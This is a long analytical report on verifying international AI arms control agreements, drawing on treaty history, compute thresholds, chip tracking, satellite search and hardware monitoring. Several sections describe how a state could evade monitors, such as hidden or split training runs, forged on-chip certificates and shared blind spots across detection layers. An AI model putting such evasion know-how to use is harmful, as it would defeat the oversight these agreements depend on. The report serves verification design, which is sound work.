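Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, with many exceptions that Wan and colleagues attribute to politics. The superpowers could each demand strict inspections because both stood to gain equally from them, while multilateral agreements had weaker verification even for weapons that were just as dangerous. For AI, Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and inspections triggered by particular events to be more feasible than deep access to models and training data.

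A high score describes what a treaty's text provides and, judging by the table, is a poor guide to whether the treaty will last. The Limited Test Ban Treaty showed that a treaty doesn't need elaborate provisions if violations are visible from outside. An AI agreement with few inspections could resemble that treaty if violations were easy to see, or the Biological Weapons Convention if they were easy to hide.

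In the same database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that all ten clauses protecting satellites and other national monitoring from interference were in bilateral treaties. They recommend such a clause for a multilateral AI treaty, which would be new. They also found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring, such as cameras and sensors, eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. A state that suspects another can demand a visit, called a *challenge inspection*, but they warn that states tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful protector. They would therefore let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically.

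They also identify differences between AI and earlier weapons that a better treaty text would not remove. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, but the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyber weapons. Inspection procedures written for chemical weapons in 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. After an American satellite found the Krasnoyarsk radar, the Soviet Union took almost seven years to start dismantling it. AI capabilities could change between three and fourteen times in that period.

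## Is AI the kind of technology that arms control can limit?

States have limited some *dual-use* technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military applications. Rockets launch satellites as well as warheads, and enrichment plants make fuel for reactors as well as bombs. Many people doubt that arms control can work for AI because the same chips and models serve both purposes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that nearly all technology is dual-use, so this alone can't explain why some agreements fail. They look instead at two properties that vary between technologies.

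*Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. The harder this is, the more monitoring an agreement needs. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more an inspector learns about things the agreement doesn't cover. These two properties help explain why the transparency-security trade-off is severe for some weapons and mild for others.

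### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- **Physical properties.** A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship, while a lethal microbe is too small to see.
- **Development pathway.** A country can get most of the way to a nuclear bomb through a civilian energy programme, because the two overlap until the final stage.
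- **Deployment.** In the 1970s the superpowers launched civilian rockets from well-known sites above ground but kept their nuclear missiles in silos.
- **Speed of conversion.** If a state can quickly turn a civilian product into a weapon, others have little time to notice.

Integration depends on how many uses a technology has and how cheap each additional unit is. Drones have many uses, and each additional one is cheap. Inspectors who visited a civilian drone factory to check a ban on armed drones might discover weak points in other military drones, how many the country could build in a war, and how its companies design their best commercial products. A nuclear energy programme is expensive and isolated, so inspecting it reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use nuclear inspectors for industrial espionage,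 but they didn't mention any wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

### What happened with 24 weapon technologies

Vaynman and Volpe graded 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapons platforms. Some changed category over time, which produced 29 episodes.

| Combination | Episodes | Example | Typical result |
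|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 | Few obstacles to agreement |
| Hard to distinguish, few uses | 6 | Nuclear technology | Agreement possible with intrusive inspections |
| Easy to distinguish, many uses | 16 | Warships | Agreement possible with national intelligence or restricted inspections |
| Hard to distinguish, many uses | 5 | Space technology since 1970 | Almost no agreements |

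They call the last combination the "dead zone". Besides space technology, it contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in the zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke on a huge scale.

Space technology began in the category easiest to limit. Early satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American officials were confident they could recognise a Soviet bomb in orbit. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned such bombs, and the United States relied on its own intelligence to check compliance. In the following decade, both countries built spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and their armed forces and companies came to depend on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons then failed. Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the Space Shuttle, which the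 Americans considered civilian. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too much.

Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the 1972 limits on missile launchers possible, but Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that missiles had become easier to distinguish from space rockets. By 1962 American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but it could not separate the space programme from the missile programme because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 the missiles were in silos and the space rockets had become larger, so analysts could easily tell them apart. Satellites also improved in these years, so it is hard to know how much each change contributed.

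These two histories are more convincing than the overall count, because five episodes is a small sample, and three of the six episodes involving technologies that were hard to distinguish but had few uses also ended without an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe used a codebook to grade the technologies, but they already knew which negotiations had failed. They claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder, other things being equal, not that it determines the outcome.

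### Where AI fits

Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings, and states would refuse because the same algorithms might be running in other weapons and commercial products.

This is a prediction rather than a finding, because AI isn't one of the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe excluded components (such as microprocessors), technologies that only improve other weapons (such as electricity), and means of production. They note that most of these would fall into the dead zone and that no international agreement limits them. But they add that states had little to gain from limiting them, so the lack of agreements proves little. A government that considers frontier AI dangerous could have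 much more to gain from limiting it.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI is less suited to arms control than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on all eight dimensions it compares. It calls AI "unobservable" because AI is software, but this overlooks the data centres used to train it.

### Clusters, models and weapons

An agreement on AI could limit training clusters, trained models or the software in autonomous weapons, and each falls in a different place in Vaynman and Volpe's scheme. Where each falls also depends on what the agreement forbids. If a limit applies to every large training run, monitors only need to tell permitted runs from forbidden ones and don't need to know which are military.

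| Object | Can monitors tell permitted from forbidden? | What could inspections expose? | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training clusters | Partly, because the site is visible but the computation is not | Commercial methods and perhaps military work | Between warships and nuclear plants |
| Trained models | Hardly at all | The model itself, which inspectors could copy | Biotechnology since 1953 |
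| Autonomous weapons software | Rarely from outside | How the weapon works and how to defeat it | Drones since 2006 |

**Training clusters** are the most promising of the three. Daley places them between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, which is neither. A large cluster is easy to see, but it may do civilian and military work at the same time. Governments could reduce this overlap by keeping the largest training runs at separate sites that do no military work, which would make the sites more like nuclear plants, but they would lose some flexibility in how they use their chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious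 effort that included installing special hardware.

The effect of a compute threshold also changes over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite research showing that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. If the same rate applied to frontier models, then after three years a training run at a fixed threshold would produce a model that had originally required 16 times as much computation. Some models also perform better when they compute for longer during use, without any new training run. Daley therefore considers training compute a useful warning sign for now, but not a permanent measure of what AI can do.

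**Trained models** fall clearly into the dead zone. The weights look the same whatever the owner intends, and converting a model to military use may take only a new instruction or some cheap additional training. Copies also spread easily. Lamberth and Scharre report that free equivalents of GPT-3 and DALL·E, two early OpenAI models, appeared within 15 months, and that Meta's LLaMA model leaked online although the company tried to restrict access. A limit on the number of copies would be almost impossible to verify. Governments could still require developers to guard the weights of dangerous models, but this would work only while few organisations had them.

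Outside observers cannot see autonomous weapons software, even when the weapon is plainly military. Inspectors could examine the code, but the owner could install a different version after they left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest banning a broader, visible category, such as all small armed drones, autonomous or not. This seems more workable for large vehicles than for small drones, since Vaynman and Volpe find that many military drones look like civilian ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

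### Is it a mistake to count and cap AI?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, an essay for the National Institute for Public Policy in the United States. They argue that AI is a general-purpose capability rather than a class of weapon that inspectors can count and treaties can cap, and that states compete over what produces it, such as chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. According to a note at the end of the essay, Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

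Dodge and Hochberg's example is a strong objection to limits on trained models, but a weaker one to limits on the inputs used to make them. They claim that computing time can't be inspected or capped. Yet they also want the United States to deny advanced chips to China, which it can do only if it knows where the chips go. If a government can track chips for export control, an agreement could also limit them.

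Dodge and Hochberg could reply that export controls don't need China's consent. That is an advantage, but they acknowledge that enforcement has gaps. Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have tried to rent such chips through cloud services. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the Western lead in key inputs will last only five to ten years. If that lead ends, the United States will need China's agreement for any further limit on Chinese computing. Lamberth and Scharre favour export controls too, but they warn that cutting a country off from chips encourages it to build its own supply chain. A future agreement would then have fewer places at which to monitor chips.

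Arms control could also limit uses of AI instead of its capabilities. Lamberth and Scharre compare AI to the industrial technology of the nineteenth century. States could not have banned industrialisation, but they agreed on rules for submarines, aircraft and poison gas without restricting engines or chemistry. Several of those rules failed, but not because the weapons were hard to define. A 1995 ban on blinding lasers forbids weapons designed to blind people permanently, whatever the laser's power. Lamberth and Scharre considered it a success as of 2023.

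Vaynman and Volpe recommend a similar approach for technologies in the dead zone. Governments would regulate behaviour that others can observe, and accept that they can respond only after the damage is done. Lamberth and Scharre suggest rules for how autonomous ships behave near other vessels, modelled on a 1972 American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. A breach would usually be visible and do limited damage. Rules on behaviour offer much less protection against a model that could give its owner a lasting lead. They would also be hard to apply to AI inside a nuclear command system, because rivals couldn't observe what it was doing.

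Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat while American courts force American companies to comply. This objection isn't specific to AI, and they make the same complaint about nuclear treaties with the Soviet Union. If they are right about China's intentions, a better choice of what to limit won't be enough.

### Why states restrained some weapons and not others

Lamberth and Scharre consider how much states want a deal, a question Vaynman and Volpe set aside. In their account, the *desirability* of arms control depends on a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible it seems, whether because it causes needless suffering, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Nuclear weapons are far more destructive than chemical weapons, yet states have banned chemical weapons worldwide and not nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are much more useful to their owners. Arms control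 therefore succeeds most often with weapons that aren't especially valuable. This is discouraging for AI arms control, because many armed forces expect AI to transform war.

The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply with it and check that others do, and how many countries have to join. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban on "AI" would be unclear because people disagree about what the term covers.

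Accidents can also destroy restraint. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both avoided bombing cities. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint soon collapsed. An autonomous weapon that misidentified a target could start a similar cycle of retaliation.

Large training runs are easier to limit than drones in one respect, because only a few countries can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them, while many can build a drone.

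A formal treaty may matter less than the fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which one side's violations of the laws of war almost always led to violations by the other. They also count the superpowers' limited deployment of anti-satellite weapons as tacit restraint, while Vaynman and Volpe use the same weapons as their main example of failed negotiations. So the dead zone may rule out treaties that need verification but still allow tacit restraint, which is easier to abandon.

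### Do timing and process matter more?

Wan, Tefera and colleagues at Uppsala University put less weight on technology in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*. They examined 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight, not even a duty to report or consult. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Missiles and chemical plants did not become much harder to inspect between those decades, so technology does not easily explain the drop. Wan and colleagues attribute verified agreements to rare periods when rivals feel highly vulnerable to each other but also have some mutual trust.

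Wan and colleagues think a better process could help create such an opportunity. Talks on cluster munitions had stalled in a United Nations forum where any state could block a decision. In 2007 a group of states started separate negotiations, with a goal agreed beforehand, a two-year deadline, voting, and a role for campaign groups. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories. Wan and colleagues recommend the same method for autonomous weapons.

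The cluster munitions treaty also shows the limits of this method. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and Russia and Ukraine have used the weapons since. Cluster munitions have no civilian counterpart, so the treaty avoided the problem that Vaynman and Volpe consider most serious. A treaty on autonomous weapons might still stigmatise them, but a limit on frontier training would achieve very little without the United States and China.

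The case for acting early is stronger. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that states should seek restraint before a technology takes military forms or becomes hard to restrict. They accept that treaties that count and ban objects are poorly suited to AI, and that the danger depends less on the model than on who uses it and which decisions it can influence. They therefore want AI companies to discuss with governments and weapons experts how to release advanced models, because restraint is much harder after release. The history of space technology supports their argument. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, but within a few years spacecraft had become too hard to tell apart for them to ban anti-satellite weapons.

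Acting early also means writing rules before anyone knows how a technology will develop. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the ban technically allowed. A limit on training compute could fail in the same way if developers found a way to build dangerous models with little training.

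## How could a violation of an AI agreement be found?

A training run large enough to break an agreement needs chips, electricity, a building and staff, and any of these can reveal it. A run on fewer chips is harder to notice, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a cheater needs.

### The size of a forbidden run

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 100,000 H100s 29 days and 10,000 H100s about 290 days, at the speed used earlier of about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 70 MW by themselves and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the network. Newer chips might need 200 MW. The smaller cluster would draw a tenth as much as the larger H100 cluster, or about 15 MW. Both runs consume roughly 100 gigawatt-hours,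 so a cheater saves no electricity by using fewer chips. The smaller site is less conspicuous, but monitors have ten times as long to find it.

An agreement would have to count computing power rather than chips, because newer chips do more work. Conversion figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that one B200, a later Nvidia chip, has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so 4,000 B200s could replace about 10,000 H100s. Researchers use the unit "H100-equivalent" for this reason.

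Runs of this size are also becoming common. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. If the trend continues, there will be about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Monitors would then have to pick out a forbidden run from many permitted ones.

### How better algorithms help a cheater

Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, slightly faster than the image-recognition trend that Lamberth and Scharre cite. The table shows how long a cluster would take to match a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

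| H100-equivalents | Today | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 10,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 32 days | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 2.6 years | 320 days | 107 days |

After two years, 10,000 chips can do in about a month the work that once took 100,000 chips. At the slower image-recognition rate, they would need about 46 days, so the problem doesn't depend much on the exact rate.

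Negotiators could leave the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and accept that developers may legally train increasingly capable models. If they instead lowered it to about 10²⁵ FLOP after two years, monitors would have to find smaller clusters. The four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the threshold for an outright ban at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would need almost eight years to reach the highest threshold and three days to reach the lowest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest, and therefore requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

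Shorter runs also leave less time for detection. If monitors have a 10% chance of finding a site each month, they have a 63% chance of finding it during a 290-day run but only an 11% chance during a 32-day run. The real difference is probably smaller, because someone may also notice the cheater collecting the chips and building the site before the run.

The growing supply of chips has a similar effect. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months during a pause. In his example, the pause can last 18.9 months before the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest that cheaper monitoring can extend a pause by about a year, not indefinitely. *Verifying International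 Agreements on AI* similarly argues that no agreement is likely to keep a fixed capability out of reach indefinitely, so governments should use the time to understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread.

### Four ways to break the agreement

A government could use an undeclared cluster or misreport its work at a declared site. It could also split a run across several sites, perhaps in different countries, so that none looks large enough to matter. Or it could gain a dangerous capability without a large run, for example by improving an existing model through post-training or by stealing another country's weights.

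Monitoring large-scale computing mostly misses violations of the last kind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only work that uses thousands of chips for months, and it acknowledges that a frontier model might be dangerous even when its owner runs it on a small scale.

A sensible cheater will choose the method that monitors are least likely to detect. Suppose monitors would catch 90% of false reports from declared sites but only 30% of hidden clusters. The agreement's effective detection rate is then about 30%, and catching 99% of false reports would not raise it.

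*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of monitoring, each meant to cover every route to a large-scale violation: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network, sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It gives satellites and searches for hidden sites only a supporting role, because a determined state could get around them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies more on physical access, arguing that inspectors inside a data centre can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet.

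### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for buildings, partly because a training run split across many sites might leave no large building to find. Chip production is also unusually concentrated. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Monitors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. Inspectors would then check a random sample of sites, using the chip counts and cameras described earlier.

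Inspectors could start this work immediately if governments let them in. Accounting for the 20 million or so frontier AI chips already in circulation would be much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that public records might leave about a million of them without a known owner, enough for ten clusters of 100,000. This is a rough upper limit on what someone could hide, not evidence that anyone is hiding chips. *Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, is more optimistic. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records would help find the rest. The remaining 1.5% of the present stock would be about 300,000 chips.

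American export controls have already tested chip tracking, with poor results. *Diversion and resale* estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), roughly a third of the country's computing power. Public allegations account for nearly 300,000, and the rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%. Evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud influenced this assumption.

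Even a direct count of chips can leave questions unanswered. Epoch AI cites reporting that a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 in the company's data centres. Under an agreement, someone would have to explain the gap, though it doesn't prove that the company diverted any chips.

The smuggling estimate doesn't measure secret training. Many of the chips passed through dozens of dealers to different buyers, and the Chinese government may know where they are. That government had no reason to help the United States enforce controls aimed at China, but under an agreement it would have promised to help. Export controls therefore show how badly tracking works without help from the buyer's government, and monitors would face the same problem if that government decided to cheat.

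Police methods can help investigate particular suspects. Fortune (2025), citing Reuters, reported that American authorities had hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers. Nobody could follow millions of chips this way, but the possibility of a tracker makes diverting any shipment riskier.

### Looking for hidden sites

Satellites already provide much of the public evidence about AI data centres. Epoch AI combines high-resolution images with permits to estimate the power and computing capacity of the largest sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one independent check among several in a future agreement.

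Satellites can't see chips through a roof, so analysts look mainly for cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how this equipment becomes a weaker clue as clusters get smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Known data centres drawing at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant far too large for an ordinary building of that size | 335 to 1,325 |
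| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a container | 10,000 to 30,000 |

They also report a test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW and missed every smaller one, but the sample was small and the owners weren't trying to hide their sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors can't rule out that a state is hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* predicts that intelligence agencies will be able to locate sites of around 10,000 chips.

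Looking for smaller sites also produces more false alarms, because there are more of them to screen. Suppose a screening method wrongly flags 2% of ordinary data centres. Inspectors would make 20 wasted visits if they screened 1,000 of these sites. If they screened 20,000, they would make 400, and the host government could reasonably complain.

Electricity records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, just as a large cluster does. The records belong to utilities, which a cheating government may control.

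Infrared cameras can detect a data centre's waste heat, but some surroundings hide it better than others. Teague and colleagues examined underwater data centres because a satellite would probably miss their heat except in shallow, calm water. They still consider such sites an unlikely way to cheat. Building one requires specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships, and monitors can watch both. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist worldwide. Large training runs also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

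A training run split across many small sites would avoid most of these searches. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the research institute MIRI, used a simulator to study this threat to MIRI's own draft superintelligence treaty. The simulations showed a gap in the treaty, which defined a cluster by its processing speed but not its memory. MIRI calculates that adding a memory limit would nearly double the cheater's costs and require five times as many sites. Technicians would then have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and keeping everyone involved quiet would be very hard.

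The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried, so these figures are uncertain. The result also depends on monitors having already found most of the world's chips. If hundreds of thousands were missing, a cheater would have more computing power.

### Finding out what declared chips are doing

After inspectors have counted the chips in a data centre, they still need to know what the chips compute. The chips could record this themselves. Many chips already have some form of *secure boot*, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, showing which code and data produced which model. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, so nobody without the key should be able to forge it.

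The same key could show roughly where the chip is. A server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within about 750 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light.

On-chip records would give monitors the most direct view of a computation, but they depend on hardware held by the suspected state. If that state extracted the key, it could forge certificates and locations. Chip security has a discouraging record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On-chip monitoring may therefore have to wait for a new generation of chips.

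Separate devices avoid part of this problem, since both governments could design them together and take samples apart to check them. A *network tap* records data passing between machines, and analysts compare it with what the declared job should produce. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every data-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap would compute a *hash*, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor could later choose a hash and demand the data behind it, and altered data would not match the hash.

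A tap is useful only if little traffic bypasses it, as MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* emphasises. The paper also says the monitor has an advantage, because a state that wants to keep an agreement alive loses if inspectors catch it once, whereas a hacker can usually keep failing until one attempt succeeds. The most thorough taps would sit between individual chips, but engineers would have to redesign the surrounding hardware to install them.

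*Analog sensors* measure power, temperature or electromagnetic signals. Monitors use them for *compute accounting*, which means estimating how much work the chips did and subtracting the work the operator declared. Monitors could check the declarations by repeating random parts of a declared run on a trusted cluster and comparing the results.

Compute accounting is never exact, and small errors matter more as the number of chips grows. A site with 100,000 H100s can perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a month. If monitors can't account for 5% of that, a cheater would need 20 months to complete a forbidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. With the same error across a national stock of a million chips, it would take two months, provided that the cheater could combine the unexplained work into one run.

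Monitors could also restrict how fast data flows between groups of declared chips, an approach *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours. Each group could still answer users' questions, which takes little outside communication, but could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. This probably needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. It is one of the more promising ideas for preventing split runs at declared sites, though it does nothing about hidden sites.

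Most of these devices are not ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the great majority of its methods need years of research, although engineers might design and test one secure processor for existing chips in under two years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a monitoring system that operators could add to existing hardware, but it is still at the design stage. Monitors who wanted small margins of error might also need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

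### People who know

A large secret project needs many people, and any of them might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these figures exclude many of the workers who built and maintained the data centres. Monitors could meet employees regularly in private, compare their accounts for inconsistencies, and offer rewards and protection to those who report violations. Intelligence agencies could recruit sources or intercept communications without the monitored government's cooperation.

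If each of 287 participants independently has a 1% chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. With 30 participants, it is 26%. A government would choose the 30 people it trusted most and watch them closely, so the real figure could be much lower. The number of people a project needs may also fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

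Governments already know how to run intelligence services and whistleblower programmes, so they could use these methods sooner than most of the technical ones. Nobody knows how well the methods would work against a determined state, and a defector may come forward very late, as happened with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

### How much do several layers add?

Several mediocre methods can add up to a good one if they fail independently. If each of six layers has a 30% chance of detecting a violation in a given month, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

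1 − 0.7⁶ = 88%

In Coe and Vaynman's model, with the values used earlier, that would be more than the 50% detection needed to deter a builder with a 20% monthly chance of success, and almost the 90% needed to deter one with a 30% chance.

But one cause can defeat several layers. Suppose that in 40% of cases the cheater has found a blind spot that all six layers share, and that in the other 60% each layer has a 50% chance of success. Each layer still detects 30% of violations on average, but together they detect:

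0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁶) = 59%

Adding more layers with the same blind spot couldn't raise the chance of detection above 60%. Waiting longer wouldn't help either if the blind spot lasted, and a cheater who knew about it would have little reason to fear being caught.

Such blind spots seem likely. A small team of loyal engineers could defeat whistleblower programmes, interviews and human intelligence together. An unregistered chip has no tap or sensor on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls its layers "largely independent", and they may be for known data centres. But for a hidden cluster of older chips, the technical layers depend heavily on how well monitors had tracked those chips.

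Layers can also strengthen each other. A state that wants to tamper with chips or monitoring devices has to involve more specialists, any of whom might report it. So an additional layer is most valuable if defeating it requires different people, equipment or suppliers from those needed to defeat the existing layers. For example, if satellites are already in use, adding a whistleblower programme would help much more than adding a second kind of satellite.

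### Why weapons software is harder to check

Nearly all of these methods depend on the size of the computation, and a military AI system may not need a large one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it could help to check limits on military models, but notes that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow applications. Suppose a targeting model for a drone takes 10²¹ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft superintelligence treaty lets anyone own without registering them, could train it in less than two days. The training run would also be a tenth of the size at which the treaty starts to monitor training, which is 10²² FLOP.

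Once trained, the model can run on a chip inside the weapon, far from any data centre with taps or power meters. Inspectors could compare the hash of the weapon's software with that of an approved version, if they could trust the weapon's report of its contents.

To verify that a whole force complies, inspectors would have to sample thousands of weapons and repeat the check after every software update. A secret training run takes days or weeks, which gives monitors time to look for it, but an army could comply throughout peacetime and load the forbidden software just before a war.

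That leaves mainly human sources. Programmers, testers and operators may know whether a weapon can attack without human approval, and some might say so. But they work under military secrecy, and a government reluctant to let inspectors question the staff of a commercial laboratory is unlikely to let them question its own weapons engineers.

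## Can monitoring prove compliance without exposing secrets?

To check a limit on the size of training runs, a monitor has to know how large a run was, but not how the developer trained the model or what the model can do. A government that could prove the size of a run and keep everything else secret would have much less reason to refuse inspections. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked on the same problem for decades.

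### What an inspector could learn in a data centre

Nuclear inspectors can tell reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* that computations leave no such physical trace. An inspector can't look at a rack of chips and tell what they worked on last month, so the inspector has to ask for records or measurements, which contain much more information than the inspector needs. The table builds on Daley's examples.

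| What the monitor examines | What it shows about compliance | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and the links between them | Whether the site could carry out a forbidden run | How quickly the country could expand its AI work in a crisis |
| Power use and network traffic over time | Whether the chips seem to be training a large model | How often the laboratory runs experiments and where its bottlenecks are |
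| Training code and data | Which run the chips carried out | Methods that a rival could copy |
| Saved copies of the weights | Whether the developer's account of the run is true | The model itself |
| List of jobs and customers | Whether someone ran an undeclared job | Which military and intelligence agencies use the site |

A rival that obtained a model's weights would have the model at once, and knowing the training methods would help it build its own. If it knew which buildings did military work, it could attack them in a war, and if it knew which component was in short supply, it could choose the sanctions that would hurt most. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that governments may one day guard such information as closely as the location of their nuclear weapons.

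### Three ways to hide what the treaty does not cover

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on *managed access*, which lets the host of an inspection shield secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Before a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals on the convention's lists, and it may ask inspectors to pick a set number of buildings rather than enter all of them. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the room holds nothing forbidden. Nobody knows how well this would work against a determined cheater, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

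Data centre inspections could use most of these rules. The host could cover its screens, escort inspectors to racks they had picked at random, and let them compare the chips' serial numbers with a register. Inspectors could check the number of chips this way, but not what the chips compute, because covering the screens to protect secret work would also hide forbidden work.

Nuclear warheads pose a similar problem, because the radiation that shows a warhead is real also reveals details of its design. One solution is to measure very little. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes the two missiles as identical from the outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so a simple neutron detector could tell them apart.

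A more detailed measurement needs an *information barrier*, a sealed device that measures the warhead, compares the reading with agreed criteria, and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. But the host may suspect that the device is storing the reading, and the inspector may suspect that the host has rigged it to show green. British and Norwegian scientists tried to address both concerns by designing a barrier together, so that both sides knew exactly what it contained.

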